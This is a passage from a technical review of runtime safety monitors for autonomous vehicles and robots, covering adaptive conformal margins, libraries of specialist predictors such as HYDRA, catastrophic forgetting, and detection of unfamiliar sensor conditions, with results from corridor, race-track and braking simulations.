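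| Steps | Guaranteed coverage, γ = 0.005 | Guaranteed coverage, γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48% | 84% |
| 200 | 79.5% | 88.5% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| 10,000 | 89.8% | 90.0% |

At the lower rate, the bound allows every forecast in the first 23 steps to fail. Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound is close to the best possible just after the start, unless the initial level happens to be good.

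The higher rate looks better in the table, but three failures in a row would push the working level below zero. The margin would then be infinite, and the monitor would raise an alarm at every step until the level recovered. A matching bound in the other direction limits excess caution, but only over long runs. At the lower rate, a monitor could cover every error for 1,810 steps without violating that bound.

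### Good coverage on average, poor coverage now

A long-run average can hide long periods of poor coverage. In principle, a method could meet a 90% target by using an infinite margin nine times out of ten and one that is too small the tenth time.

Gibbs and Candès checked for this by averaging coverage over 500 trading days at a time. With a fixed error level, coverage drifted far from the 90% target for four of the 12 shares, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage stayed about as close to the target as chance would allow. But 500 forecasts is two and a half times the length of a full corridor run, and a dangerous corner may last only a few dozen steps.

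The adaptive rule can also make coverage less steady when conditions have not changed. An ideal monitor that fails with probability 0.1 at each step would average 1,000 failures in 10,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 30. Under the adaptive rule, the count can never exceed that average by more than 21, so the rule has to widen the margin after chance runs of failures, as it would after a real shift.

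Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out when this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. They study methods whose average coverage after T steps must be within a constant times T^(−β) of the target, whatever the data. The adaptive rule with a fixed rate has β = 1, the strictest case. For β up to 1/2, they prove a method can meet this constraint and still match ordinary conformal prediction's step-by-step accuracy when conditions are stable. For larger β, the total error in step-by-step coverage must grow at least as fast as T^β, compared with √T for the ordinary method. Their algorithm reaches the best possible growth rate by using the ordinary margin and overriding it only when the failure count is about to break the constraint. A monitor designer may therefore do better with a looser long-run guarantee.

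Other work tries to improve coverage over short periods. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds on short-term coverage without requiring the size of the shift in advance. Dixit and colleagues describe the method as running several learning rates in parallel and giving more weight to those that have recently worked best. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the program calculates errors and margins so that they respond sooner. It keeps the same update rule and therefore the same long-run guarantee, so that guarantee is a poor guide to how quickly a monitor responds.

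### Outcomes that arrive five steps late

The update depends on whether the last forecast failed, but the outcome of a five-step forecast isn't known until those steps are over. If a car enters a corner at step 100 and its forecasts become too optimistic, the first evidence arrives at step 105. By then, five more forecasts have gone out with margins that don't account for the corner.

Dixit and colleagues handle the delay by updating with a time-lagged error, the error of the forecast whose outcome has just arrived. They note that their guarantee covers only forecasts one step ahead. Extending it to longer forecasts would require errors at different times to be independent and identically distributed, which they acknowledge they are not.

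Lin and colleagues apply the same theorem to a five-step window, on the grounds that the window's robustness is a single predicted value. But each forecast's error is still known only five steps later, which leaves a gap in the proof. Their algorithm compares that error with the newest margin, whereas the alarm used the margin from five steps earlier. Suppose the margin was 0.05 at step 100 and the forecast made then turns out to be 0.08 too high. If the margin has grown to 0.10 by step 105, the algorithm records a success, although the margin used at step 100 was too small.

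The program could close this gap by storing each margin and comparing the error with the margin in force at the time. The working level could then fall slightly further below zero before the program detected this, and the guaranteed coverage at 200 steps would drop from 79.5% to about 77%. In both of Lin and colleagues' simulations, the measured coverage stayed within the original bounds, so the gap may matter little in practice.

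### From coverage to safety

Coverage concerns forecast errors, but the people in the car care about collisions. Lin and colleagues connect the two with a theorem. If the predicted robustness exceeds the margin at every step of a run, so that the monitor never raises an alarm, then the probability that the system satisfies its requirement, averaged over the steps, is at least

1 − δ − (δ + γ)/(Tγ).

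This is the same figure as the coverage bound, 79.5% for 200 steps. As with the direct method, every missed violation is also a coverage failure, so the coverage bound also limits missed violations.

The theorem applies only to runs without any alarms, so a single alarm removes its guarantee for the whole run, including the steps before the alarm. Selecting alarm-free runs would undermine an ordinary conformal guarantee, because they may be those in which the forecasts were too optimistic. Apart from the problem with the delay, the adaptive bound still holds for these runs, because it limits the number of failures in every run.

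A more serious weakness is that the theorem's guarantee is an average over steps. In a run of 200 steps with no alarm, the theorem allows 41 five-step windows to contain a violation. A crash at a single moment falls within only five windows, so a car could hit a wall in every run without an alarm and still satisfy the theorem. Longer runs don't help, because the number of failures it allows never falls below 21. A car that is safe at four steps out of five also meets the 79.5% bound without a monitor.

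In the experiments, the satisfaction rate in silent runs stayed above the bound and approached 100%. It dropped suddenly at sharp corners and other places where driving was hard, and an average over the whole run is least informative there.

Neither the robust nor the adaptive method improves the forecasts, so the margin has to grow when forecast errors grow. In the noisier corridor, Lin and colleagues' adaptive margin caught more violations than the simple one but also raised more false alarms. Reducing both missed violations and false alarms requires a predictor that suits the new conditions.

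## Keeping a library of models for past operating conditions

A model library keeps a separate model for each operating condition, which is a set of circumstances, such as a dry road or a faulty sensor, under which the system behaves in a characteristic way. When a new condition arises, the library stores a new model and leaves the old ones unchanged. The alternative is to continue training an old model on the new data, but a neural network trained this way often becomes worse at predicting the conditions it learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

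### Why a retrained predictor forgets

A neural network uses the same parameters in every condition, and training changes them to reduce the error on the current data. If those data include no examples from earlier conditions, the error in those conditions can rise. Lin and colleagues observed this in the corridor with three of the 21 lidar beams missing. Their original trajectory predictor made poor forecasts at the corners. After further training on the stretches with large errors, it did better at the corners but worse on the straight sections.

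In *Foundation vs. Specialized Models*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting in forecasting models of very different sizes. They trained each model on a sequence of four datasets and tested it on all four after each stage. One sequence used artificial signals made of sine waves. The other used French electricity data: residential consumption, solar output, one household's consumption and wind output. SAMformer, a model with about 100,000 parameters, had an error of 0.45 on the first artificial dataset just after learning it, and 2.04 after learning the other three. The error of TimesFM 2.0, which has 500 million parameters and broad prior training, rose from 0.11 to 0.68.

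As an alternative to a library, Karaouli and colleagues also tried replay, which keeps a sample of old data and the model's own predictions for that sample, and mixes both into later training. The table gives the average error over all four datasets at the end of each sequence. The last column is for four separate models, each trained on one dataset, which is equivalent to a library that always selects the right model.

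| Data and model | Retrained in turn | Retrained with replay | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, SAMformer | 2.28 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Artificial, TimesFM 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Electricity, SAMformer | 1.69 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Electricity, TimesFM 2.0 | 1.65 | 1.43 | 1.47 |

Replay removed most of the forgetting, and on the electricity data a library could add little beyond that. Separate models had a large advantage only when the model was small and the datasets were very different. SAMformer's error was 1.30 even when it learned all four artificial datasets at once, so this small model lacked the capacity to fit them all. Lin and colleagues' corridor predictor, with two layers of 200 neurons, is also small.

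*DECODE* (Li, Zhu and Liu, 2024) compares a library against replay on a task closer to safety monitoring, predicting a vehicle's path over the next six seconds. The models learned roundabouts, then highways, then urban intersections. Each model predicts six paths, and the error is the average distance between the true path and the best of the six. After the first, second and third stages, the error on roundabouts was 0.47, 9.01 and 2.49 metres for a model retrained on each setting in turn, and 0.52, 0.53 and 0.58 metres for the library.

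Replay was again about as accurate as the library. After the third stage, its average error over the three settings was 0.64 metres, compared with 0.65 for the library, although the library was better at predicting where the path would end (1.53 metres against 1.65). It is therefore hard to choose between the two methods on accuracy alone. A library is also useful for safety work because the tests engineers have already run on an old model still apply to it.

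### From stored errors to new predictors

Lin and colleagues combine a library with the adaptive margin described in the previous section. Their monitor performs six operations at every time step.

1. It compares the last five states with the stored clusters, which are groups of similar past trajectories, and selects the predictor that belongs to the closest one.
2. It uses this predictor to forecast the next five states.
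3. It computes the robustness of the forecast.
4. It updates the margin using the error of the robustness forecast made five steps earlier.
5. If this error is large in either direction, it saves the ten states involved, which are the five that the predictor received and the five that followed.
6. It raises an alarm if the predicted robustness is below the margin.

The monitor saves a stretch when its error exceeds a threshold, which is the 80th percentile of errors in ordinary conditions for the corridor and the median for the race track. In ordinary conditions, it would therefore save about a fifth of corridor stretches and half of race-track stretches.

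Later, a program groups the saved stretches with K-means clustering. This algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each stretch to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its stretches, and repeats the last two steps until the centres settle. Lin and colleagues choose the number of clusters by the elbow method, which stops adding clusters once another one would barely improve the fit. They keep only clusters with a high share of high-error stretches. For each of these, they train the original predictor further on the cluster's stretches and store the result in the library as a new predictor, alongside the original.

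Suppose the car is approaching a corner with five beams missing, and the original predictor forecasts that it will come no closer than 0.45 metres to the wall, which gives a robustness of 0.15 (all figures in this example are invented). Five steps later, the car has come within 0.31 metres of the wall, so the true robustness was 0.01 and the error was 0.14. With an error threshold of 0.05, the monitor saves the stretch. After training, a new predictor might forecast 0.33 metres at the same place, which gives a robustness of 0.03. With an alarm margin of 0.06, this would trigger an alarm, but the original robustness of 0.15 would not.

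The clusters group trajectories by shape, regardless of cause, so an "operating condition" in this library can be a part of the course as well as a sensor fault. In the corridor with three missing beams, for example, the library needed one predictor for corners and another for straight sections, and the monitor switched between them as the car went round.

### Results in the corridor and on the race track

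For the corridor, Lin and colleagues recorded 200 runs in each of the four altered conditions with missing beams or noisy readings. The second case study used a race car on a two-lane track. Its controller, a neural network trained with one other car on the track, took as input a grid of nearby vehicles and a grid of the road surface. The altered conditions, with more cars on the track, had 85 to 99 usable runs each. The trajectory predictor was AgentFormer, a transformer that models how vehicles influence one another.

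They compared the full monitor with four simpler ones, which used the bare forecast, the simple conformal margin, the robust margin and the adaptive margin without a library. The table gives averages over ten trials for the harshest conditions of each type. It omits the robust margin results because of the doubts raised about them in the previous section.

| Condition | Monitor | Recall | Precision | Timeliness (steps) |
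|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 5 beams missing | Bare forecast | 0.48 | 1.00 | 2.91 |
| | Simple margin | 0.56 | 0.85 | 3.13 |
| | Adaptive margin | 0.56 | 0.92 | 3.11 |
| | Adaptive margin and library | 0.94 | 0.76 | 4.75 |
| Corridor, noise up to 1.0 | Bare forecast | 0.79 | 0.97 | 4.02 |
| | Simple margin | 0.90 | 0.79 | 4.49 |
| | Adaptive margin | 0.96 | 0.61 | 4.80 |
| | Adaptive margin and library | 0.98 | 0.79 | 4.89 |
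| Race track, up to 5 other cars | Bare forecast | 0.82 | 0.71 | 4.16 |
| | Simple margin | 0.90 | 0.67 | 4.52 |
| | Adaptive margin | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.88 |
| | Adaptive margin and library | 0.98 | 0.59 | 4.93 |

With five beams missing, the monitor without a library gave about 56 correct warnings and 5 false alarms for every 100 violations. With the library, it gave about 94 correct warnings and 30 false alarms. With strong noise, the library raised correct warnings only from 96 to 98 but reduced false alarms from about 61 to 26. On the race track, false alarms fell from about 83 to 68, a difference no larger than the usual variation between trials.

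### Why precision fell in one condition and rose in the other

Before the library was added, the amount of correction the adaptive margin made varied widely. With five beams missing, the simple margin still covered 88% of errors, close to the 90% target, so the adaptive rule had little to correct and the monitor caught no more violations than with the simple margin. Most forecasts were good, and the bad ones were probably concentrated at the corners, where violations were likely. Better forecasts at the corners produced many more alarms, some of them false.

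With strong noise, the simple margin's coverage had fallen to 72%, so the adaptive rule had already widened the margin enough to catch nearly every violation. Better forecasts let the rule narrow the margin again, which removed false alarms.

A further reason, according to Lin and colleagues, is that the library had less to learn from with five beams missing. Only 30% of the robustness forecasts then had errors above the threshold for saving, compared with 44% under strong noise. Average position error fell from 0.095 to 0.055 with noise, but only from 0.103 to 0.081 with missing beams, still well above the 0.052 of ordinary conditions. The margin has to cover the remaining error, which lowers precision.

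The weighting of training runs may also have contributed. For missing beams, the team gave runs that ended in a crash 80% of the weight in further training. For noisy beams, it gave them no weight, because crashes were less common. A predictor trained mainly on crashes will probably forecast more of them, which raises recall and lowers precision. No reported test separates this effect from the others.

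On the race track, the library reduced the average position error from 0.634 to 0.268, lower than the 0.332 measured with one other car. But precision stayed low. Even without the margin, the forecast had a precision of only 0.71, so the margin was not the only source of false alarms.

### What the monitor takes for granted

Lin and colleagues assume exact knowledge of the state, the map and the obstacles, so their monitor had the car's correct position even while the lidar was failing. In a real car that uses lidar to locate itself, the fault would also give the monitor wrong positions. The monitor would then use those positions both to select a predictor and to check its past forecasts.

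They also assume a fixed safety requirement. A new formula would change the robustness errors, so both the margin and the choice of stretches to save would be out of date.

Retraining takes a lot of computation, and Lin and colleagues name it as a bottleneck. The original corridor predictor needed 55 passes through its training data, while the new ones needed 2,000 to 4,000 through theirs. Engineers also chose the learning rate, the number of passes and the weight on crashes separately for each type of fault, which requires some knowledge of what has changed. Until retraining is finished, the monitor can only use its old predictors with a wider margin.

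The tests also favoured the library. All 200 runs in each altered corridor condition started from the same position and heading, so the test runs probably resembled the training runs. Lin and colleagues appear to have built a separate library for each altered condition, so no library had to cover both missing beams and noise. They also do not report how the library performs in ordinary conditions, where mistakenly selecting a new predictor could make the monitor worse.

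Even a perfect library would improve only the warnings, because the controller would still steer badly with beams missing. Lin and Lee describe a complementary approach in which a program transforms incoming data into a form the learned component can handle. Their group has tested it on image classifiers, using images affected by weather and corruption.

### HYDRA and the case against one global model

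*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) proposes a library with stricter rules. The library, HYDRA, consists of small models called specialists. Engineers test each specialist, then freeze it so that later training can't change it. They also declare its validity domain, the set of conditions in which its tested error limit applies. HYDRA is only a design, with no experiments so far.

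One argument against a single global model is that a smooth model may blur abrupt changes, such as when a car passes from dry road to ice or a freely moving robot arm touches a table. Neural networks also tend to fit slow variations more easily than fast ones, so a global model may smooth away a brief signal of a developing fault.

The argument most specific to safety is that a library lets engineers reuse more of their earlier test evidence. Updating a global model can change its behaviour in every condition, so engineers may have to repeat all their earlier tests. Adding a specialist model leaves the other specialists unchanged, although engineers still have to retest whatever the specialists share, including the rule that chooses between them. Spotorno and colleagues stress that frozen models do not by themselves satisfy any functional-safety standard.

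In *Certifiable State Integrity in Cyber-Physical Systems*, the first version of their paper, Spotorno and Fröhlich (2026) argued that updating a global model can never fully reconcile learning new conditions with remembering old ones. In the revised version, they treat forgetting as possible but not inevitable, which fits the replay results better.

### Selecting or blending the specialists

HYDRA's selection rule, which its developers call the Governor, gives every specialist a weight based on recent observations. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The prediction is the weighted sum

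π₁S₁(x) + π₂S₂(x) + … + πₖSₖ(x),

where Sᵢ(x) is the prediction of specialist i for the current input x and πᵢ is its weight. Giving one specialist a weight of 1 selects it outright, as in Lin and colleagues' monitor. Any other weights blend several predictions.

Blending the specialists' predictions can hide a possible violation. Suppose one specialist predicts that the car will be 0.50 metres from the wall and another, equally credible, predicts 0.20. With equal weights the blend is 0.35 metres, which satisfies the 0.3-metre limit even though the second specialist predicts a violation. A monitor could avoid this by using the lower of the two robustness values, just as Skurka and colleagues' monitor uses the highest risk, but it would raise more false alarms.

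Spotorno and colleagues recommend selecting a single specialist when the conditions are clearly separate. They allow blending only if a mixture makes physical sense and all the specialists' outputs lie in a common safe set that is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Safe paths around a pillar do not form a convex set, because the average of a path to the left and a path to the right can run into the pillar.

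Blending can also make predictions more sensitive to small changes in the input. Suppose no specialist's output changes by more than L units per unit of input. With fixed weights, the same limit applies to the blend. If the weights depend on the input, the limit becomes

L + BM,

where B is the largest output any specialist can produce and M is the fastest rate at which the weights can change in total. With L = 1, B = 10 and M = 0.5 (invented figures), the limit rises from 1 to 6. Tests on individual specialists therefore do not establish how stable the blended prediction is.

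### The admission test

Lin and colleagues add a predictor for every cluster that passes their threshold. HYDRA requires a candidate to earn its place on data held back from training. Engineers admit it only if

- the best existing specialist, or the best permitted blend, has an error above the declared tolerance;
- the candidate's error is within the tolerance;
- the improvement exceeds a minimum fixed in advance, after allowing for uncertainty;
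- the candidate passes tests of its inputs and outputs, of the physical constraints that all specialists share, and of its effect on the existing system.

An admission test for a safety monitor should measure errors in the moments before violations as well as over whole runs. Suppose, for example, that the test only required the average position error in the corridor, taken over whole runs, to be within 0.06. The additions to Lin and colleagues' library would pass under strong noise, where the error fell from 0.095 to 0.055. They would fail with five beams missing, where the error fell only to 0.081, even though they raised recall from 0.56 to 0.94.

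The test makes sense only if a manageable number of specialists can cover all the system's intended operating conditions. Spotorno and colleagues call this the local compressibility condition. To check it, engineers would plot each specialist's error against its size and see whether the error falls to the tolerance within the available memory and computing time. If the error levels off above the tolerance, or the library has to keep growing, the approach is unsuitable for that system.

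### Alternatives to a library

Test-time adaptation keeps one model and adjusts its parameters or internal statistics as new data arrive. It needs no library or selection rule, and Spotorno and colleagues acknowledge its appeal when conditions change gradually and storage is limited. They object that the deployed model is no longer the one engineers tested. Adaptation errors can accumulate, and someone has to decide when to restore an earlier version. A library leaves old models unchanged but cannot respond to a new condition until engineers have trained and admitted a new specialist.

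A large enough model, trained on enough kinds of time series, might also need little adaptation. TimesFM gives this some support, since it forgot less than the smaller models in both of Karaouli and colleagues' sequences. But it still forgot, and with replay, SAMformer came within 0.04 of TimesFM's average error on the electricity data with one five-thousandth of the parameters.

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Universal Time Series Foundation Models Rest on a Category Error* that scale cannot solve the problem, because time series from different fields share a format but differ in meaning. A drop to zero may indicate a disconnected sensor in battery data, but a shop closed for the night in sales data. This objection is weaker for a large model trained only on vehicles, and Dai and colleagues support large models for groups of closely related fields.

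Engineers have also used banks of models for decades. The interacting multiple model method, published in 1988, runs several filters side by side, each based on different equations, and updates the probability of each from its prediction errors. Spotorno and colleagues say that this method may still be better when reliable equations exist. HYDRA extends it to learned models and adds declared validity domains and a check that at least one stored model fits.

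### Selection errors

A library's usefulness depends on how often the monitor chooses the right model. Lin and colleagues do not report this for their monitor, but Li and colleagues do for their program, which estimates how probable the current scene is under each specialist's training data and selects the specialist with the highest value. It chose wrongly in 12 of 6,001 scenes from roundabouts, highways and intersections, which are easy to tell apart. In a harder test, with ordinary and dangerous traffic in the same simulated streets, it mistook 9 of 513 dangerous scenes for ordinary ones.

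Such errors can be serious. A model specialised for roundabouts had an average error of 65.87 metres when applied to highway scenes. When Li and colleagues combined its output with that of a general model, giving the specialised model less weight in unfamiliar scenes, the error fell to 0.84 metres. A general fallback model can therefore reduce the error, provided the monitor detects when a scene is unfamiliar to the specialised model.

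Dai and colleagues point out that two processes can produce the same short history and then diverge, so no selection rule can tell them apart from that history alone. Their example is the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which could be a random walk with an upward drift or a controlled approach to a target of 10. The controlled approach they describe would actually slow down at every step, so it would not produce this exact series, but the argument holds. A car on a straight stretch may have the same last five positions whether or not all its lidar beams are working, and the difference appears only at the corner. More information can resolve the ambiguity. A count of working beams would reveal this fault at once, but Lin and colleagues' monitor reads only the car's state.

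### Switching and growth

Switching between models can destabilise a system even if each model works well alone. For outright selection, Spotorno and colleagues cite a standard condition from control theory. It uses a Lyapunov function for each mode of the system, a measure of how far the system is from its resting state. Suppose this measure shrinks at rate α within every mode, and a switch can multiply it by at most μ. The system is stable if the average time between switches exceeds

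ln(μ)/α.

If a switch can double the measure and the measure shrinks at a rate of 0.5 per second, switches must be more than 1.4 seconds apart on average. This condition does not cover blended predictions or neural controllers for which nobody has found such a measure. The condition matters most when the selected model helps to control the machine. Lin and colleagues' predictor does not steer the car, but frequent changes of predictor could turn the alarm and a backup controller on and off together.

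Library size is another open problem. Spotorno and colleagues hypothesize that a system will add new specialists less often as it gains experience. However, their admission test can produce overlapping specialists, and its results may depend on the order in which conditions occur. Li and colleagues reduce the storage needed with a hypernetwork, a network that generates each specialist's parameters from a short code, so each new condition adds little more than a code.

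This saving conflicts with HYDRA's main principle of freezing old specialists, because the hypernetwork keeps learning and can change them. A training penalty discourages such changes but does not prevent them. In Li and colleagues' tests, the highway error rose from 0.520 to 0.595 metres after the system learned intersections, though wrong selections may account for part of the increase. Engineers would have to retest old specialists after every addition, which freezing them was meant to avoid.

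Spotorno and colleagues outline an experiment that could settle some of these questions. A vehicle would drive from dry asphalt onto a slippery patch, with noisy sensors, unfamiliar tyres, gradual changes in friction, and faults that look like a change of road surface. HYDRA would be compared with a fixed global model, test-time adaptation and a bank of conventional filters, all using the same backup controller. The main measures would be violations of safety limits, braking performance, unnecessary interventions, and the time each system takes to detect the change and recover from it.

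## Recognising conditions that no stored model covers

A rule that selects the closest stored model always returns one, however poor the match. If Lin and colleagues' car met ice for the first time, its monitor would still select one of its existing predictors, and the problem would first show up five steps later, when the forecast proved wrong. A library therefore needs a separate test that can reject every model in it. The test can measure how far the current sensor data are from stored examples, or how badly the stored models are predicting.

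### Comparing sensor data with stored examples

In *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees*, Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2024) store representative camera images or lidar scans, which they call memories. They measure distance with structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches in two images. This measure is designed to match human judgements of similarity, so random noise affects it less than it affects most neural networks.

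To choose the memories, a program picks a training image at random, stores it, and sets aside every image within a distance d of it. It repeats this with the remaining images until every training image is within d of a memory. It then tries replacing single memories with other images and keeps any change that reduces the total distance from the training images to their nearest memories. The result resembles K-means clustering, except that each cluster centre is a real image, since an average of two road scenes would be a blur that matches no road. In one test, the program reduced about 2,000 images to 141 memories in ten minutes.

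During operation, a new image's score is its distance from the nearest memory. The monitor compares this score with those of held-out calibration images and calculates a p-value:

(number of calibration scores at least as large + 1) / (number of calibration scores + 1).

Suppose 4 of 1,000 calibration images are at least as far from their nearest memory as the new image is. The p-value is then 5/1001, or about 0.005. If the new image comes from the same conditions as the calibration images, the probability of a p-value this low is at most 0.005.

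Yang and colleagues combine the p-values of the last n frames into their harmonic mean,

n / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ),

and raise an alarm if it falls below a critical value, which is slightly lower than the permitted false-alarm rate ε. In six frames, one p-value of 0.005 and five of 0.5 give a harmonic mean of 0.029, which would not trigger an alarm at ε = 0.01. Four values of 0.005 and two of 0.5 give 0.0075, which would. The window is meant to stop one odd frame from causing an alarm, but its protection is limited. A single frame farther from the memories than all 1,000 calibration images has a p-value of 1/1001, which brings the mean down to 0.006 even if the other five frames are ordinary.

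### How much the false-alarm limit covers

Yang and colleagues prove that a window of ordinary data triggers an alarm with probability at most ε. This limit applies to each window separately. Their camera takes 20 frames a second and their training runs average about 120 frames, so a typical run contains about 115 windows of six frames. At ε = 0.01, the limit allows an average of 1.15 false alarms per run, or about 720 in an hour of ordinary driving. The monitor raised no alarms in 26 ordinary test runs, but that is too few runs to rule out a false alarm in one run in ten.

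The proof also assumes more than the data provide. The 1,000 calibration images came from only about 20 runs, and images from the same run resemble each other, so they provide far less information than 1,000 independent images would. The formula for the critical value also fails for some kinds of dependence between frames. For example, suppose two p-values add up to 0.02 whenever either is below 0.02, and are otherwise equal. Each is valid alone, but their harmonic mean is 0.01 or less in 2% of cases. This problem is probably less serious than the small number of runs, because real neighbouring frames are more likely to have similar p-values than one low and one high.

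Newer monitors for robot arms often limit false alarms over a whole run. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) limits the probability of an alarm at any point in a successful run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) sets the same kind of limit using a threshold that changes during the run. Both guarantees require new runs to be exchangeable with the successful runs used for calibration.

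*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) presents a monitor that limits the chance of a false alarm over an entire deployment. After each run, a neural network receives one old sample and one new one, in random order, and predicts which is newer. If nothing has changed, it has a 50% chance of being right. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, and multiplies it by 1.46 after each correct prediction and by 0.54 after each wrong one. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 100, which has at most a 1% chance of ever happening without a shift. Even if every prediction is correct, this takes 13 runs, so the method can detect that a fleet's cameras are deteriorating but is too slow to warn of an imminent crash.

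### Results with cameras and lidar

Yang and colleagues tested the memories on a simulated emergency braking system whose training data showed only cars ahead, in daylight and light rain. The monitor detected all 74 runs in heavy rain and all 27 runs in each of four other conditions: darkness, fog, snow and a bicycle ahead. Such an alarm can be valuable, since in the bicycle runs the braking system's network misjudged the distance to the bicycle and the car hit it. The monitor can also highlight the pixels that differ most from the nearest memory, and in this case those pixels marked the cyclist.

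The study compared the memory monitor with two detectors based on autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. One treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of unfamiliarity, and the other examines the compressed code. The reconstruction detector also caught every altered run, but raised an alarm in 2 of the 26 ordinary runs. The code detector missed every run with heavy rain, fog, snow or a bicycle. The memory monitor took 19 milliseconds per frame. The other two took 56 and 107 milliseconds, too slow for a camera that delivers a frame every 50 milliseconds.

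Another test used lines painted on the road to mislead a self-driving car. The memory monitor flagged all 105 runs, but only 64 ended in a crash. In those runs, the alarm came on average 60 frames before the crash. The alarms correctly identified the unfamiliar lines but did not distinguish the runs that crashed from those that didn't.

The hardest test used a small F1Tenth car whose controllers had learned to steer in simulation. Reflective walls deflected its lidar beams, so the lidar registered open space where there was a wall. Of 236 test runs, 55 ended in a crash. The second column below gives the share of crashes preceded by an alarm from the monitor, and the third gives the share of alarms in runs without a crash.

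| Monitor | Crashes predicted | Alarms without a crash | Average warning (scans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories, 10 scans, d = 0.2 | 86% | 36% | 22.7 |
| Memories, 10 scans, d = 0.3 | 91% | 41% | 24.5 |
| Memories, 20 scans, d = 0.3 | 75% | 18% | 13.7 |
| Reconstruction | 86% | 77% | 120 |
| Compressed code | 98% | 76% | 130 |

The two autoencoder detectors barely improved on raising an alarm in every run, which would have been wrong 77% of the time, but the memories did carry information about crashes. The memories' needless alarms do not violate the guarantee, because it covers only data like the calibration runs, and reflected beams are unlike those runs whether or not the car crashes.

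### What has followed the memories

The memory paper's four authors all later worked on Lin and colleagues' monitor, which has no alarm for unfamiliar conditions. The monitor still uses comparison with stored examples, but only to choose a predictor. Lin and colleagues mention memories as a possible replacement for their K-means centres.

Other groups still compare new images with stored ones, but use learned features. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on 3,700 images from a robot arm reaching for a door handle. The network turns each image into 2,048 numbers, and the monitor raises an alarm if these are too far from the numbers for the nearest stored image. On 467 new frames, of which 96 showed a blocked view or another anomaly, the monitor's recall was 0.82 and its precision 0.74. It raised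 false alarms on motion blur and missed a collision with the handle that the wrist camera did not show clearly enough. The team chose the alarm threshold by its F-score on labelled frames, which does not guarantee a limit on the false-alarm rate.

*Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines a runtime monitor as a score of how much a run so far differs from successful runs. Current versions look at the robot's plans as well as its surroundings, and *EgoOddball* (2026) describes two of them. FIPER combines how unfamiliar the camera images are with how scattered the robot's possible next actions are, and STAC checks whether successive plans agree with each other.

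*EgoOddball* also warns that if failed runs last longer than successful ones, such monitors can score well just by measuring time. In one published test, a plain counter scored a perfect 1.000, where guessing would score 0.5. When the testers restricted another monitor to the early part of each run, its score fell from 0.979 to 0.637. High early-warning scores therefore mean little unless the comparison gives every run the same amount of time.

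### HYDRA's three signals

Stored images reveal unfamiliar surroundings, but a change in tyre grip may not change the camera image. HYDRA, the proposed library of frozen specialist models, would instead detect signs that its specialists no longer describe the system. Its coverage-gap monitor combines the size of the prediction error (the residual), the spread of the weights that the Governor gives to the specialists, and how long the mismatch lasts or how fast it grows.

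None of these would be reliable alone. A large residual can come from a faulty sensor or a gust of wind as well as from a new operating condition. The weights can also mislead. On a straight road at constant speed, specialists for dry and icy surfaces may make the same forecast, so the Governor splits the weight evenly even though both are right. Now suppose two specialists have errors of 0.5 and 0.9 metres, and each normally has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres (invented figures). A Governor that weights specialists by likelihood would give nearly all the weight to the first, because the observation is e²⁸ times as probable under it. The weights would show no disagreement, although the first specialist's error is five times its normal size.

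*When World Models Lie* (2026) reports a similar weakness in robots that use a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe after each action. Several copies of the model can still largely agree with each other even as their predictions diverge from what the robot observes. This favours using the residual as the main signal and the weights as supporting evidence.

The persistence signal separates a lasting change from a single spike, but waiting to see whether a mismatch lasts reduces warning time. The signal can also detect gradual decline. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists other slow signs that a monitor could track, such as repeated replanning, tasks taking longer than usual, and safety filters stepping in more and more often.

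### A threshold fitted to the largest errors

The monitor needs a threshold above which a residual counts as abnormal, and one that normal operation crosses very rarely. Under the conformal rule, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 past errors. Spotorno and colleagues suggest extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the largest errors and extends it beyond the data. Above a sufficiently high level u, the probability that a residual R also exceeds a higher threshold τ is approximately

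(1 + ξ(τ − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. A larger ξ means that extreme errors are more common.

Suppose 5% of normal residuals exceed 0.10 metres, and the fit gives σ = 0.02 and ξ = 0.2 (again invented). Limiting false alarms to 1 in 1,000 readings requires a threshold that only 2% of these large residuals exceed, which is 0.22 metres by the formula. If the true ξ is 0.4, the same threshold produces 2.4 false alarms per 1,000 readings. Few observations lie that far out in the tail, so such an error in ξ is hard to detect.

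Spotorno and colleagues say the threshold is not a certified false-alarm guarantee, because it depends on the choice of u and on how well the curve fits. Neighbouring residuals also tend to be large together, so they contain less information than the same number of independent readings. A shift in conditions changes the tail as well. They recommend thinning out clusters of large residuals before fitting, then testing the threshold once on held-out runs and reporting the measured false-alarm rate with its uncertainty. If the fit is unstable, engineers should recalibrate or use a cautious fallback.

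Even a perfect threshold would control only false alarms. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that engineers can measure how often a novelty detector raises an alarm in normal conditions, but not how often it catches unknown conditions, because nobody has a representative sample of them. Engineers can calculate how much a specific check catches. If half of all out-of-scope use of a driving function happens outside Germany, and a location check catches 99% of that, the check catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope use. Likewise, the results for rain, fog and bicycles describe only those conditions and do not give a detection rate for novelty in general.

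### Unfamiliar but safe: the cartpole

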